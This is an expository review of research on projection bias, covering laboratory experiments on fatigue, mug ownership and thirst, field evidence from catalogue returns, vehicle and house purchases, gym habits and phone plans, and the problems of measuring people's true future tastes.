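People guessed well about others in their own state. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers by 50 percent, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers by 21 percent. Because the tired predictors had themselves been fresh about twenty minutes earlier, inexperience explains much less of their error, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch regard the 21 percent as their cleanest measure of projection. If the same percentage applies to fresh predictors, about 1.4 rounds of their error of 3.4 rounds per dollar came from projection and about 2 from not yet knowing what the work would be like.

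The strongest evidence comes from 223 predictors who guessed twice about the same fresh workers. Their first guesses, made after 5 rounds, were accurate. After 20 rounds, they lowered their guesses by 19 percent, although they had learned nothing in between that gave them a reason to. About a quarter fewer guesses were then close enough to earn the bonus.

But these workers may have learned in rounds 6 to 20 that the task was worse than it had seemed, and then assumed that the fresh workers already knew this. That would be an error about other people's information, not about their tastes. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch accept that this could be part of the explanation.

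Anchoring was strong enough to hide the bias. The 8.4 in the table comes from predictors who had made no earlier guess. Another group had already made a guess about tired workers when they themselves were fresh, and had guessed much too high. Once tired, they guessed 11.2 for fresh workers, which is above the true figure. A researcher with data from this group alone might have concluded that tired people do not project their tiredness.

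People whose guesses about others resemble their own choices may not be making a mistake. Someone who knows little about other people can reasonably treat herself as a sample of one, an argument that Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch take from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a September 2025 experiment in which 300 people made a set of choices and then predicted the average choices of other participants, as a comparison for how far people project their own choices onto AI systems. A match between people's choices and their predictions could come from this reasoning. In the counting experiment, a tired predictor who reasoned this way would have used her memory of being fresh to guess about fresh workers, so her tiredness should not have affected her guess.

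Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch use the predictors' own willingness to work to estimate a parameter similar to α, the weight people give to their own current state when guessing about someone else. The estimate is 0.23 if each extra round of work is as burdensome as the last, and 0.41 if the burden rises with the square of the number of rounds. Changing a doubtful assumption about how the burden grows therefore nearly doubles the estimate.

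People seem to mispredict others more than themselves, since fresh workers were wrong by 30 percent about their own later answers and fresh predictors were wrong by 50 percent about other people's. To predict someone else's answer, people have to work out what they would do in her state and then judge how similar she is to them, and they can go wrong at either step. But the comparison depends on the assumption that people were about as uncertain how tedious the task would become for themselves as for others. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch note that if people had no such uncertainty about themselves, they would be projecting slightly more onto their future selves than onto others.

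### Mugs and the price of ownership

The mug experiments measure tastes in dollars, which avoids most of the problem that people may use a rating scale differently. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein. People who had just received a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, and people without one would pay only $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would want $4.39.

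If the state is owning a mug, the true difference between owners' and buyers' prices is $4.52. Owners underestimated it by $2.08 and buyers by $1.98, so their α would be 0.46 and 0.44. The two errors are nearly equal, as they should be if one α applies to both groups. However, everyone had just named their own price, and they might have started from that figure and adjusted too little. Such anchoring would produce the same pattern even if people could easily imagine how the other side felt. They were also guessing about other people, so the two α values may partly reflect a belief that others are more like themselves than they are.

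Loewenstein and Adler removed the second complication by asking people about themselves. They showed participants a mug and told them to imagine owning it and being able to exchange it for cash. The participants wrote on a form the lowest sum they expected to accept. After a delay, the experimenters gave them the mug and an identical form, and they asked for significantly more. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch put the underestimate at about 31 percent. Here anchoring would have reduced the measured bias, because people who remembered their first answer would have tended to repeat it. Present bias is also an unlikely cause, since both forms concerned a simultaneous exchange of the mug for cash.

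### Separating projection bias from present bias

In the effort and snack experiments, present bias is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Schilbach points out that someone who doesn't foresee her own impatience will mispredict in the same way whatever her state, while projection bias makes her forecast change with her state. This difference helps to separate the two errors, but researchers need to vary the date of the consequences independently of the decision-maker's state.

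Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured the bias with 100 participants over seven weeks. The participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for immediate work than for any later date. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people gave future costs and rewards 83 percent of the weight they gave immediate ones.

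In one experiment, people chose how many tasks to do either before or after doing some work. Those who had just finished working chose 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks than those who had not yet started. Projection bias, unlike present bias, predicts that people will promise less work for a later date because they are tired today.

In the two-state calculation, the numerator is the 4 to 12 percent fall in the work people promised for later, and the denominator is the percentage fall that tiredness causes in the work they would do straight away. For example, if finishing a batch of tasks reduced the work people would do straight away by 20 percent, an 8 percent fall in promised work would mean an α of 0.4. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that Augenblick and Rabin's own estimates of α run from 0.27 to 0.53, with a warning that these depend on strong assumptions about how the unpleasantness of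 effort rises.

A small study of heroin patients shows both effects side by side. Badger and colleagues asked 13 people in treatment what they would pay for an extra dose of buprenorphine, a substitute that prevents withdrawal symptoms. The patients already received a regular dose and had experience of getting an extra one, so the choice was not unfamiliar. Schilbach gives the median answers:

| | Extra dose later today | Extra dose next week |
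|---|---|---|
| Just after the regular dose | $50 | $35 |
| Two hours before the regular dose | $75 | $60 |

Waiting a week lowered the price patients would pay for an extra dose by $15, whether or not they were short of the drug, as present bias or ordinary discounting would. Being short of the drug raised the price by $25 for both dates, as projection bias would. We can't calculate α by dividing one $25 by the other, because a dose later today is also in the future, so both prices rely on forecasts. To find α, we would need to know what patients would pay for an extra dose at that very moment. If being short of the drug raised that price by $50, α would be 0.5. Schilbach attaches a "small-sample alarm" to the study, and with 13 people a single patient can move a median a long way.

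Projection bias can also distort measurements of present bias. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day online experiment on how well people foresee their own impatience. Participants chose 14 percent fewer transcription tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted that they would choose 10 percent fewer. The researchers take this as evidence that people anticipate much of their present bias. By contrast, Augenblick and Rabin had estimated that their participants understood no more than 24 percent of theirs.

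The 2026 paper is inconsistent about whether participants made these predictions before or after the day's work. If they were tired when they made them, projection bias alone would have led them to expect to do less. Augenblick and Rabin found that having just worked had an effect of 4 to 12 percent, which is large enough to account for much or all of the predicted 10 percent. Some of what looks like self-knowledge could therefore be fatigue. Asking half the participants for their predictions before the day's work and half afterwards would show how much.

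Cerrone and colleagues also cite a result by Strack and Taubinsky that limits what experiments like the snack study can establish. If researchers see only which option people prefer in advance and which they prefer later, many accounts of what people learned in between can explain the choices. An employee who switches from an apple to chocolate might be impatient, or might have found out that morning that dinner would be late. Researchers can learn more if they also know how much people prefer an option, measured for instance in money.

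Reddinger (2025) points out that a reward promised for the future might not arrive, so people who like certainty will favour immediate rewards even if they give the present no extra weight. This further complicates studies of present bias that compare today with a later date. It doesn't affect comparisons between two predictions about the same date, unless being hungry or tired also changes how likely people think the reward is to arrive.

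### A null result, and designs that would do better

*"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow*, a partial replication with adults, did not find the bias. The experimenters made some participants thirsty and asked everyone whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Twenty percent of the thirsty group chose pretzels, compared with 21 percent of the control group. The order of the options had a larger effect, with 26.5 percent choosing pretzels when they came first and 14 percent when they came second.

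Taken at face value, the one-point difference in choices for the next day puts α near zero for thirst. But about four in five people wanted water even in the control group, which left limited room for thirst to raise that share. The two-state calculation also requires knowing how much thirst would have changed people's choices on the spot. If that effect was small, the one-point difference is weak evidence against projection bias.

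Other studies of appetite lack data needed to calculate α. *Exercise and the Timing of Snack Choice* compared choices around a bout of exercise but did not track changes in hunger, so differences in choice cannot be matched to differences in hunger. *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* shows that measuring the same people in both states is practical. Its 70 participants rated and chose foods twice, once hungry and once after a protein shake whose size depended on their metabolic rate, but they made no forecasts. If they had also chosen for the same later date on both occasions, the experiment would have provided everything needed to estimate α separately for each person.

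Kaufmann planned such an experiment for fatigue and registered the design in the AEA RCT Registry (2019). Half the participants do light work in the first session and heavy work in the second, and the other half do the reverse. By the end of the second session, both groups have done the same total amount of work and had the same chance to learn about the task, but those who just did the heavy work are more tired. Participants then say how much extra work they would do right away and how much they would do in a third session. Dividing the difference between the groups' answers for the third session by the difference between their answers for right away gives an average α that unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain.

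Kaufmann also planned to ask both questions at the end of the first session, which would give an α for each person. If funding allowed, he planned to repeat the study months later to see whether a person's α stays the same. The size of the bias may differ between people. In a master's thesis that Kaufmann advised, Batmanov found that projection bias over effort was 7.5 to 15 percent lower among participants with more pronounced symptoms of depression.

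Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch see an emerging consensus on the size of the bias, citing Augenblick and Rabin's range and a range of 0.31 to 0.50 from catalogue orders of winter clothing. The estimates overlap, but ranges this wide would overlap even if the true values were quite different. If someone predicts a change of 10 units, the true change is about 14 units if her α is 0.27 and about 21 if it is 0.53.

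## Estimates from purchases and other everyday records

The range of 0.31 to 0.50 for winter clothing comes from real orders, not an experiment. An AI system that learned from purchases would have similar records, which usually don't show how hungry, tired or cold the buyer was. To find projection bias in such records, researchers look for something that changes how much people want a product today but not how useful it will be to them later, often the weather on the day of purchase.

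Weather on the day of purchase is a better test of misprediction for products people keep for years than for short rentals. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, point out that people have good reason to rent a convertible for a few days when the sun is out, because that day is a large part of the rental. Someone who buys the car and keeps it for five years has it for about 1,800 days, so one sunny day should hardly matter.

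The weather also has to be unusual for the date. Even an unbiased buyer would rather buy a convertible in April than in October, because summer is closer. Researchers can rule out this seasonal explanation by comparing purchases on a warm April day with purchases on a normal April day in the same place.

### Winter clothes ordered on cold days

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied returns from about two million orders of cold-weather clothing. Customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder. Busse and colleagues report the same result as an increase of 0.57 percentage points, which implies a usual return rate of about 14.4 percent.

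Bushong (2025), in *Projection Bias*, a lecture for an economics course, explains why customers should return more of the coats they order on cold days. Cold weather affects a coat buyer as a fine day affects a tent buyer, so she will sometimes order a coat she does not want once the weather is milder. Unbiased customers should return fewer of these coats, because cold days tend to come in runs and a coat ordered on one is, if anything, more likely to be useful when it arrives.

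Two other explanations for weather effects poorly explain the returns. Cold weather may make people buy a coat now that they would have bought next month, but buying it earlier gives them no reason to send it back. The cold also doesn't help them judge the coat, because they order from a catalogue and cannot try it on first.

A difference between customers is harder to rule out. Cold weather may bring in people who only half want a coat and order it knowing they can return it. These people would send back more coats, so the return rate would rise even if everyone predicted their tastes perfectly.

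### From orders and returns to α

Conlin and colleagues also estimated a structural model, which describes customers' decisions in equations. Researchers look for the parameter values that make the equations best fit the records. A much simpler model can show how α might be estimated from temperature data.

Suppose that a coat is worth v − bw to a customer on a day when the temperature is w, so that each degree of warmth takes b dollars off its value. Let W be the average temperature on the days when she will own it, and w₀ the temperature on the day she orders. Her predicted value for an average later day is

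(1 − α)(v − bW) + α(v − bw₀) = v − b[(1 − α)W + αw₀]

The buyer orders as if she would wear the coat at a temperature between today's and the later average. If it is 10°F on the order day, the later average is 40°F, and the weight on the order day's temperature (α) is 0.4, she values the coat as if she would wear it at 28°F.

Her predicted value rises by αb if the order day is one degree colder, and by (1 − α)b if the later average is one degree colder. The ratio of the two effects is α to 1 − α, which does not depend on b. For example, if orders rose by 2 percent when the order day was 10°F colder, and by 3 percent when the coming winter averaged 10°F colder, α would be 0.4.

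Orders alone would be weak evidence, because a cold day could increase them just by reminding people that they need a coat. Returns add information about what the coat turned out to be worth. Suppose a coat costs $100 and sending it back is $10 worth of trouble, so a customer keeps it if it is worth at least $90 to her. On a cold day, two customers each overestimate its value by $25. The first thinks it will be worth $105 to her, but it is really worth $80, so she orders it and sends it back. The second thinks it will be worth $120, but it is really worth $95, so she orders it and keeps it. She should not have bought it, but her mistake doesn't appear among the returns. To estimate how many customers are like her, researchers have to assume how much trouble returns are and how the coat's value varies across customers.

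It also has to assume something about what customers know. In the simple model above, they know W and mispredict only how much they will want a coat at that temperature. Busse and colleagues mention a study by Krueger and Clement in which students at Brown University estimated Providence's temperature on different days of the year reasonably well. But they also cite psychological experiments suggesting that people who feel hot or cold think such weather is more likely. Researchers cannot distinguish that mistake from a misjudged taste using orders and returns.

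Temperature is also an imperfect measure of the customer's state. A coat may be a present for someone in another climate, and wind or snow may matter as much as temperature. The coat's value may not change by the same amount with each degree. If the model compares regions to estimate how a colder winter changes a coat's value, it has to account for people in cold regions who already own good coats.

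A return is a good sign of the customer's true taste only if she can accurately predict, when she decides, how much she will value the coat over the winter. If the cold spell lasts until the parcel arrives, she may still overvalue the coat when she tries it on. Some customers would then keep coats they later regret buying, and the extra returns would understate the number of mistakes.

Conlin and colleagues estimated α at between 0.31 and 0.50, which means that the customers they studied foresaw between half and about two thirds of the change in their tastes. The snack orders in Amsterdam imply similar values, although the two studies depend on different assumptions.

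### Convertibles in the sun

Busse and colleagues looked for the same error in purchases with much higher stakes. They had records of more than forty million new and used vehicles sold between 2001 and 2008 by about a fifth of American new-car dealerships. They compared the mix of vehicles sold with the usual mix for the place and time of year.

| Vehicle | Usual share of sales | Weather | Change in share |
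|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 2.6% | 20°F warmer than normal | up 0.22 points (8.5% more) |
| Four-wheel drive | 33.5% | Snowstorm of about 10 inches | up about 2 points over two to three weeks (6% more) |
| Black | 12.6% | 20°F warmer than normal | down 0.26 points (2.1% fewer) |
| Black | 12.6% | Clear sky instead of overcast | down 0.71 points (5.6% fewer) |

People bought more convertibles when the weather was unusually warm, even in November, when they would have to wait until after winter to use the car much. Unusual warmth had no effect where the average daily high was already above about 80°F. This fits the idea that buyers were responding to how pleasant it would be to drive with the roof down, since extra heat at that point doesn't make the drive more pleasant. A straight-line relation between temperature and taste, like the one in the coat example, would therefore be wrong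 for convertibles.

The weather could have changed when people bought a car without changing which car they chose. If a warm week only brought forward sales of convertibles, sales would fall below normal in the following weeks. Busse and colleagues looked for such a fall and found that a shift in timing could not explain the increase in convertible sales. They concluded that most of the increase in four-wheel-drive sales was not due to timing either, though some of it may have been.

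The weather's effect on convertible sales does not seem to come only from what buyers may learn by test-driving with the roof down on a warm day. Cloud cover had a large effect on sales, even though clouds do not prevent a test drive. The weather also influenced people who had owned a convertible before and had less to learn. If a warm day had given buyers better information, they should have been happier with their choice. But Busse and colleagues tracked individual vehicles by their identification numbers and found that buyers were more likely to trade a vehicle in quickly if they had bought it on a day with abnormal weather.

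Busse and colleagues conclude that present bias cannot easily explain effects of this size. It could make a buyer give extra weight to the drive home, but the first day is such a small part of the time she will own the car that doubling its weight would barely change the car's total value to her.

They also analysed more than four million house sales, where more time passes between the decision and the first use. They compared two sales of the same house to hold its permanent features fixed. A house with a swimming pool sold for an average of 0.4 percentage points more if the buyer signed the contract in summer instead of winter, a difference of about $1,600.

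Buyers sign, on average, two months before the sale closes. An unbiased buyer might pay a little extra for a pool she can use at once, so she should pay most when she will move in at the start of summer. But buyers valued pools very highly in contracts signed in August, although many of them would not move in until October or later. Central air conditioning also added more to the price in summer. The evidence on fireplaces is less favourable to the theory. Buyers who project the current cold onto the future should pay more for a fireplace in winter, but Busse and colleagues found no sign that they do. The value of a large plot did not change with the season either.

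Neither the car sales nor the house prices are enough to calculate α. Suppose buyers would pay $20,000 for a pool if every day were like August and $12,000 if every day were like January. Their current tastes would then differ by $8,000, and if they actually paid $1,600 more in August than in January, α would be 0.2. If their current tastes differed by only $4,000, the same $1,600 would mean an α of 0.4. We can't tell from house prices which difference in tastes is right, because no buyer faces a permanent August. The price also depends on the seller, who may value the pool more in summer too.

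### Attention as a rival explanation

Salience is another possible explanation of why the weather matters. In theories of salience, such as the one by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, people give too much weight to whatever catches their attention because it is surprising, prominent or different from its surroundings. A buyer who walks into a showroom on a sunny day may notice the folding roof and forget to think about the small boot. She could know exactly how much she will enjoy driving with the roof down in March but fail to consider it when she decides.

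Quick trade-ins and returned coats do not help separate projection bias from salience, because a buyer swayed by salience would have the same regrets. The house prices may help a little, because August heat is expected, and a theory based on surprise alone would not predict a high price for pools every August. But a pool is also more noticeable in August, when the water is blue and the neighbours are swimming, so salience remains a possible explanation. Busse and colleagues' 2015 paper on cars, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, no longer names projection bias in its title.

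Sales of household appliances suggest that attention has some effect separate from projection bias. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* (2023) finds that the air conditioners people search for and buy because of the weather are less energy-efficient. Projection bias alone would predict the opposite, because a buyer who expects the heat to last should expect to use the machine a lot and so care more about its running costs.

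People shopping for air conditioners also searched less thoroughly on hotter days, while people shopping for dryers searched more when it was warm and windy. The paper suggests that memory and attention can explain these patterns. Urgency might also explain the air conditioner result, since someone who cannot sleep in the heat has good reason to buy whichever unit can be delivered soonest.

Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, cite a similar result from Chang, Huang and Wang, who found that health insurance sales rose by about 7.2 percent on days of severe air pollution. A person buys insurance for the months to come, and one smoggy day has little effect on what the cover will be worth. If the smog makes her feel ill or worried, projection bias would lead her to overestimate how much she will value being insured when the air is clear. But the smog might also remind her of a purchase she had been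 putting off, or make her think that the air is getting worse. The extra sales are consistent with all three explanations. An assistant deciding whether to renew her policy would want to know which was true, because a reminder may have led her to a good decision she had neglected.

### Predicted and actual visits to the gym

Researchers can sometimes compare what people expected to do with a record of what they did. Acland (2009), in *What Do We Know About Our Future Selves?*, reports a field experiment that he ran with Matthew Levy at the University of California, Berkeley, and that they later published together. The state they studied was the habit of going to the gym, which, unlike the weather, they could create by paying some people to go.

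Acland and Levy recruited 120 students and staff who said they had never regularly used a gym. Everyone could earn $25 by going once in the first week. One group could also earn $100 by going regularly for the next month, while the control group received no further offer. Before and after that month, Acland and Levy asked both groups how often they would go in certain later weeks. Participants also bid for coupons that paid a fixed sum for each visit in those weeks.

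After the payments stopped, the people who had earned them made 0.256 more gym visits a week than the control group, or about one more a month. A small number of people accounted for most of this difference, and much of it disappeared over the winter holiday. Acland estimates that the habit was equivalent to a subsidy of 40 or 50 cents per visit for the paid group as a whole (the thesis gives both figures), and $4.50 per visit for those who had clearly formed a habit.

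Comparing the two rounds of predictions shows whether people foresaw the habit. Someone who fully foresees that a month at the gym will make her like it more should value a coupon for later visits as highly before the month as after it. With projection bias, she foresees only 1 − α of the change beforehand, but recognises all of it once she has the habit. Suppose the paid group predicts 0.4 more visits than the control group before the month, and 1 more afterwards. If predicted visits rise in proportion to how much people like going, α is 0.6. The control group is essential because people may revise their predictions for other reasons, such as a busier term.

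Acland concludes that people formed a gym habit and did not fully predict it. Yet in the simplest prediction task, they said they would go about three times as often as they did. He attributes this mainly to present bias they failed to foresee, since the effort of going is immediate and the benefit comes later. Their predictions were more accurate after the month than before it, although the delay between prediction and visit was the same. He infers that they had also misjudged something else, perhaps how much other work they would have.

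Underestimating the habit makes a prediction too low, while underestimating one's own impatience makes it too high. Suppose a woman predicts three visits and makes one. If she had also foreseen a habit worth a quarter of a visit, she would have predicted 3.25. A system that corrected only for projection bias would therefore predict her behaviour less accurately than she did. The correction could still be right about her tastes, because present bias may keep her at home on days when she would have been glad to have gone.

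Allcott (2021) reports similar results for social media in a randomised experiment. Temporary payments to use it less had lasting effects, which suggests that it is habit-forming. Further evidence suggested that people pay little attention to this when deciding how much to use it. People also cut their use substantially when they could set limits on it. In the study's model, self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. An app that treated all screen time as evidence of what its user values would therefore include use caused by self-control problems.

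### Phone plans and monthly bills

People choosing a mobile phone plan have to forecast their own use. In *Cellular Service Demand*, Grubb and Osborne (2011) inferred customers' forecasts from the plans they chose and compared them with their later bills. Customers underestimated how much they would want to call on average, and were too confident in that estimate. They also underestimated how much their desire to call would vary from month to month, an error Grubb and Osborne call projection bias.

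The formula from Loewenstein and colleagues shows why. Suppose a man wants 450 minutes of calls in a busy month, 300 in an average month and 150 in a quiet one, and he signs up for a plan in an average month. With an α of 0.5, he expects to want 375 minutes in busy months and 225 in quiet ones. His forecast has the right average but half the true variation. He therefore thinks a plan with 375 minutes is enough, but he exceeds it by 75 minutes in every busy month.

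Grubb and Osborne estimate that the three errors together cost customers $49 a year. The bills record variation in calling directly, so they do not have to guess at a customer's state from the weather. But calls are imperfect evidence of tastes. On many plans, a customer does not know when she dials whether the call will exceed her allowance and cost extra, so she may make calls that she would have skipped at the true price. Customers may also underestimate the variation without projecting their current tastes. A customer who plans only for a typical month would choose the same plan as one who projects her current taste.

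### Fitting a bias to each user

The studies so far estimate an effect for a whole population, but a personal assistant would need an estimate of its own user's bias. Li and Zhao try to estimate individual bias from purchases of computer games. They model a shopper who wants one game and is offered it bundled with a second at a discount. She has no present use for the second game, so her decision depends on the extra cost now and on how likely she is to want that game later.

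They object to Loewenstein and colleagues' formula because it requires the true value of the future preference, which may not be available. They also say that few researchers have studied how to estimate the formula's parameters. But comparing predictions made in two states removes the need for the true value, and Conlin and colleagues had already estimated one of the parameters, α, from commercial records.

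*Probe* replaces the weighted average with a curve, raising the probability that the user will want the second game to a power that depends on coefficients fitted for each user and each item. Suppose the probability is 25 percent, the game would be worth $20 to her if she wanted it, and the bundle costs $6 more than the single game. The second game is worth $5 to her on average, so she should not buy the bundle. With a power of 0.5, the 25 percent becomes 50 percent, the game seems to be worth $10, and she buys the bundle. With a power of 2, the 25 percent would shrink to about 6 percent.

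The model also includes a reference point for prices, which is the price people expect to pay. They feel a gain when something costs less than that and a loss when it costs more. Li and Zhao offer four ways to estimate the expected price.

The true future preference is still hard to establish, because the curve describes how a true probability is distorted and so needs that probability as its input. A shop's sales records show what people bought, so any probability estimated from them includes any errors the buyers made. The user in the example makes the same choice as an unbiased user who really has a 50 percent chance of wanting the game. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need to know how often each later wanted the games she had bought, for instance from how long she played them.

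Even with the right probabilities, the coefficients would probably not measure projection bias. Li and Zhao explain that a user overestimates her later need when her current interest is higher than her future interest, and underestimates it when her current interest is lower. The direction of the error should therefore change as her interest rises and falls, which a fixed coefficient cannot capture. If she bought half her bundles when enthusiastic and half when bored, the errors might cancel, and a strongly biased user could appear accurate. Conversely, a user who always overestimates how much time she will have for games would get a large coefficient, even if her mood never affected her forecasts.

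Li and Zhao also leave out discounting, arguing that nobody knows when the user will want the second game. A user who turns down bundles because she dislikes spending money now may therefore look like one who underestimates her future interest.

In experiments, *Probe* outperformed existing methods and balanced precision and recall better. Precision is the share of predicted purchases that happen, and recall is the share of actual purchases that the model predicts. The result is useful to a shop that wants to know who will buy a bundle. It is weaker evidence about the bias, because a model with adjustable numbers for each user can improve its predictions by capturing any stable habit, and the part of *Probe* that deals with prices may also have contributed to the improvement.

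The table below compares the field results. Its last column includes both estimates of α and changes in sales or prices, which are different kinds of quantity.

| Domain | Method | What stands in for the true later taste | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter clothing (Conlin and colleagues) | Order-day temperature and returns, with a structural model | The decision to keep or return the item | 3.95% more returns after a 30°F colder order day; α of 0.31 to 0.50 |
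| Vehicles (Busse and colleagues) | Unusual weather and the mix of vehicles sold | The usual mix for the place and season, and quick trade-ins | Convertibles' share up 8.5% when 20°F warmer |
| Houses with pools (Busse and colleagues) | Two sales of the same house | The price under a contract signed in winter | About $1,600 more in summer |
| Health insurance (Chang, Huang and Wang) | Sales and daily air pollution | Sales on days with cleaner air | About 7.2% more sales on heavily polluted days |
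| Gym visits (Acland) | Predictions before and after a paid month | Later visits, and predictions made with the habit | A habit of 0.256 visits a week, not fully foreseen |
| Phone plans (Grubb and Osborne) | Choice of plan compared with later bills | Actual use | Monthly variation underestimated; three errors together cost $49 a year |
| Game bundles (Li and Zhao) | Coefficients fitted to each user and item | An estimated probability of later need | Better prediction of purchases; coefficients not comparable with α |

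## Why a person's true future tastes are hard to observe

The field studies all infer customers' true later tastes from indirect evidence, such as a returned coat, a quick trade-in or a phone bill. Experiments on hunger can avoid this by comparing the forecasts people make when hungry and when full. Researchers can't switch people back and forth between having kidney disease and being healthy, or between being 30 and 60. To learn how wrongly people predict the effects of illness, age or long habit on their tastes, researchers have to find out what those later tastes were.

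### How a wrong measurement changes α

Suppose an option is worth 0 to a man now, he predicts that it will be worth 4, and it will really be worth 8. He foresees half of the change, so his α is 0.5. If researchers measure his later taste as 6, they will think he foresaw two thirds of the change and put α at 0.33. When the current taste is 0, the calculation is

α = 1 − (predicted taste ÷ measured future taste)

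| Measured future taste | α when he predicts 4 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.33 |
| 8 (the truth) | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.75 |

Any measurement between 0 and 4 would give a negative α, and he would seem to have exaggerated the change. Studying more people does not help if the measurement is wrong in the same direction for all of them.

Researchers have used several substitutes for the true future taste, and each depends on its own assumptions.

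| Substitute | What researchers record | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Later choices | What the person picks once she is in the new state | She picks what she values most, without impatience or the pull of an earlier decision |
| Returns and cancellations | Whether she undoes an earlier decision | She undoes it if it was a mistake, and knows by then what the option is worth to her |
| Later satisfaction | Her rating of the option, or of her life | The rating reflects the option itself, on the same scale she used for her forecast |
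| Reports from people already in the state | Ratings by current patients, for example | She would come to feel as they do |
| Memories of past change | How different people say they used to be | They remember correctly, and the coming years will resemble the past ones |

### What people choose, return or cancel

In the snack experiment, both impatience and people's earlier orders affected their later choices. Schilbach describes a harder case from the economist Thomas Schelling. Many women decide before childbirth to do without anaesthesia, ask for it once they are in pain, and regret it afterwards. Women who have given birth before do the same, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation.

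In the formula, the woman's true future taste for anaesthesia is the one she has during labour, because that is when she would receive it. But her request may also reflect present bias, since the relief is immediate and any side effects come later. If a researcher asks her a week later, her answer will depend on her memory of the pain. So neither her request nor her later answer reliably measures how much she valued the relief.

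Choices also show only which option a person prefers, not how strongly, and returns have the same limitation. Returning a coat shows that the customer didn't value it enough to keep it, but not how little they valued it.

When someone doesn't cancel, the evidence is weaker still. Suppose a streaming service costs $10 a month. A woman values it at $16 a month when she signs up and predicts that she will value it at $12 by the summer, but by then she values it at $4. Her α is (12 − 4)/(16 − 4), or 0.67. If she keeps putting off the cancellation, a system that infers from her payments that she values the service at $10 or more will estimate her α at no more than 0.33.

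### Asking people how it turned out

Asking people whether an experience was as good as they had expected works badly, because people do not remember their expectations well. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav argue in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* that people misremember their predictions and so fail to notice that they were wrong. Researchers can solve this part of the problem by recording forecasts when people make them.

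People can also be wrong about what they enjoyed. Someone who is very hungry on her first visit to a restaurant may think its mediocre food is excellent. In *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019) use the term attribution bias for this tendency to attribute to an option the enjoyment or discomfort that came from one's state at the time. Unlike projection bias, which concerns future states, it is a mistake about the effect of a past state.

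Haggag and Pope's team randomly varied how thirsty people were before they tried a new drink. The team also used data on thousands of amusement-park visitors to test whether the weather on a person's last visit affected their stated plans to return and their actual return visits. In both cases, the team found evidence that people mistook the effect of a temporary state for a lasting quality of the drink or the park. If past weather affects whether people actually return, both their ratings and their later choices can contain this error.

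An index at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics labels Haggag and colleagues' article as retracted but gives no reason. The article also has a second catalogue entry with a different identifier, so the label may refer to a duplicate record rather than the findings. Until that is clear, the results deserve some caution.

The man in the earlier example shows how attribution bias would affect estimates of α. Suppose he first tried the option in a state in which it was worth 0 to him, and that experience gets a quarter of the weight in his later report. He reports ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 0 = 6, and researchers estimate his α at 0.33. If the option had been worth 16 to him then, he would report 10, and they would estimate 0.6. His forecast and his true tastes are unchanged in both cases.

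Surprise can have a similar effect. In *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) introduced people to two unfamiliar tasks, one more unpleasant than the other. Some participants knew in advance which task they would get, while others had it decided by chance. When asked hours later, those assigned by chance were more willing to repeat the easier task, and less willing to repeat the harder one, than those who had known what to expect. They had apparently attributed their relief or disappointment to the task itself.

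This makes projection bias hard to measure, because a biased forecast itself causes surprise. The man expected 4 and got 8, a pleasant surprise of 4. If half of that surprise is added to his rating, he reports 10, and his α appears to be 0.6 instead of 0.5.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) treat misattribution as a general problem for learning from experience. Trying an option under many different conditions should help, but a person whose first visit to a park was spoiled by rain may never go back.

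### People who already live with the illness

Another approach is to ask people who are already in the state. Sackett and Torrance's dialysis patients, for example, rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39. This gap reflects projection bias, where the taste is how bad dialysis is and the state is how accustomed someone is to it. Healthy people judge dialysis largely as it would feel to someone new to it, so they expect this taste to change too little and their happiness to change too much.

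The two ratings are not enough to calculate α, because the formula also requires the value of dialysis to someone who is not used to it. If that value is 0.30, people foresee 0.09 of the 0.26 rise, and α is 0.65. If it is 0.10, they foresee 0.29 of the 0.46 rise, and α is 0.37. Both calculations also assume that a healthy person would come to value dialysis at 0.56, which may be wrong for several reasons.

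*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested some of these reasons by recording people's moods as they occurred. The study matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, participants carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and they rated how they had felt just before each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Before and after that week, they estimated how much of their time they spent in each mood.

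| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for a life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected, on average, to be unhappy on dialysis, but the patients' average mood was pleasant. The difference between the two groups' measured moods could easily be due to chance. The study had an 80 percent probability of detecting a true difference of 0.23, so a small difference is still possible.

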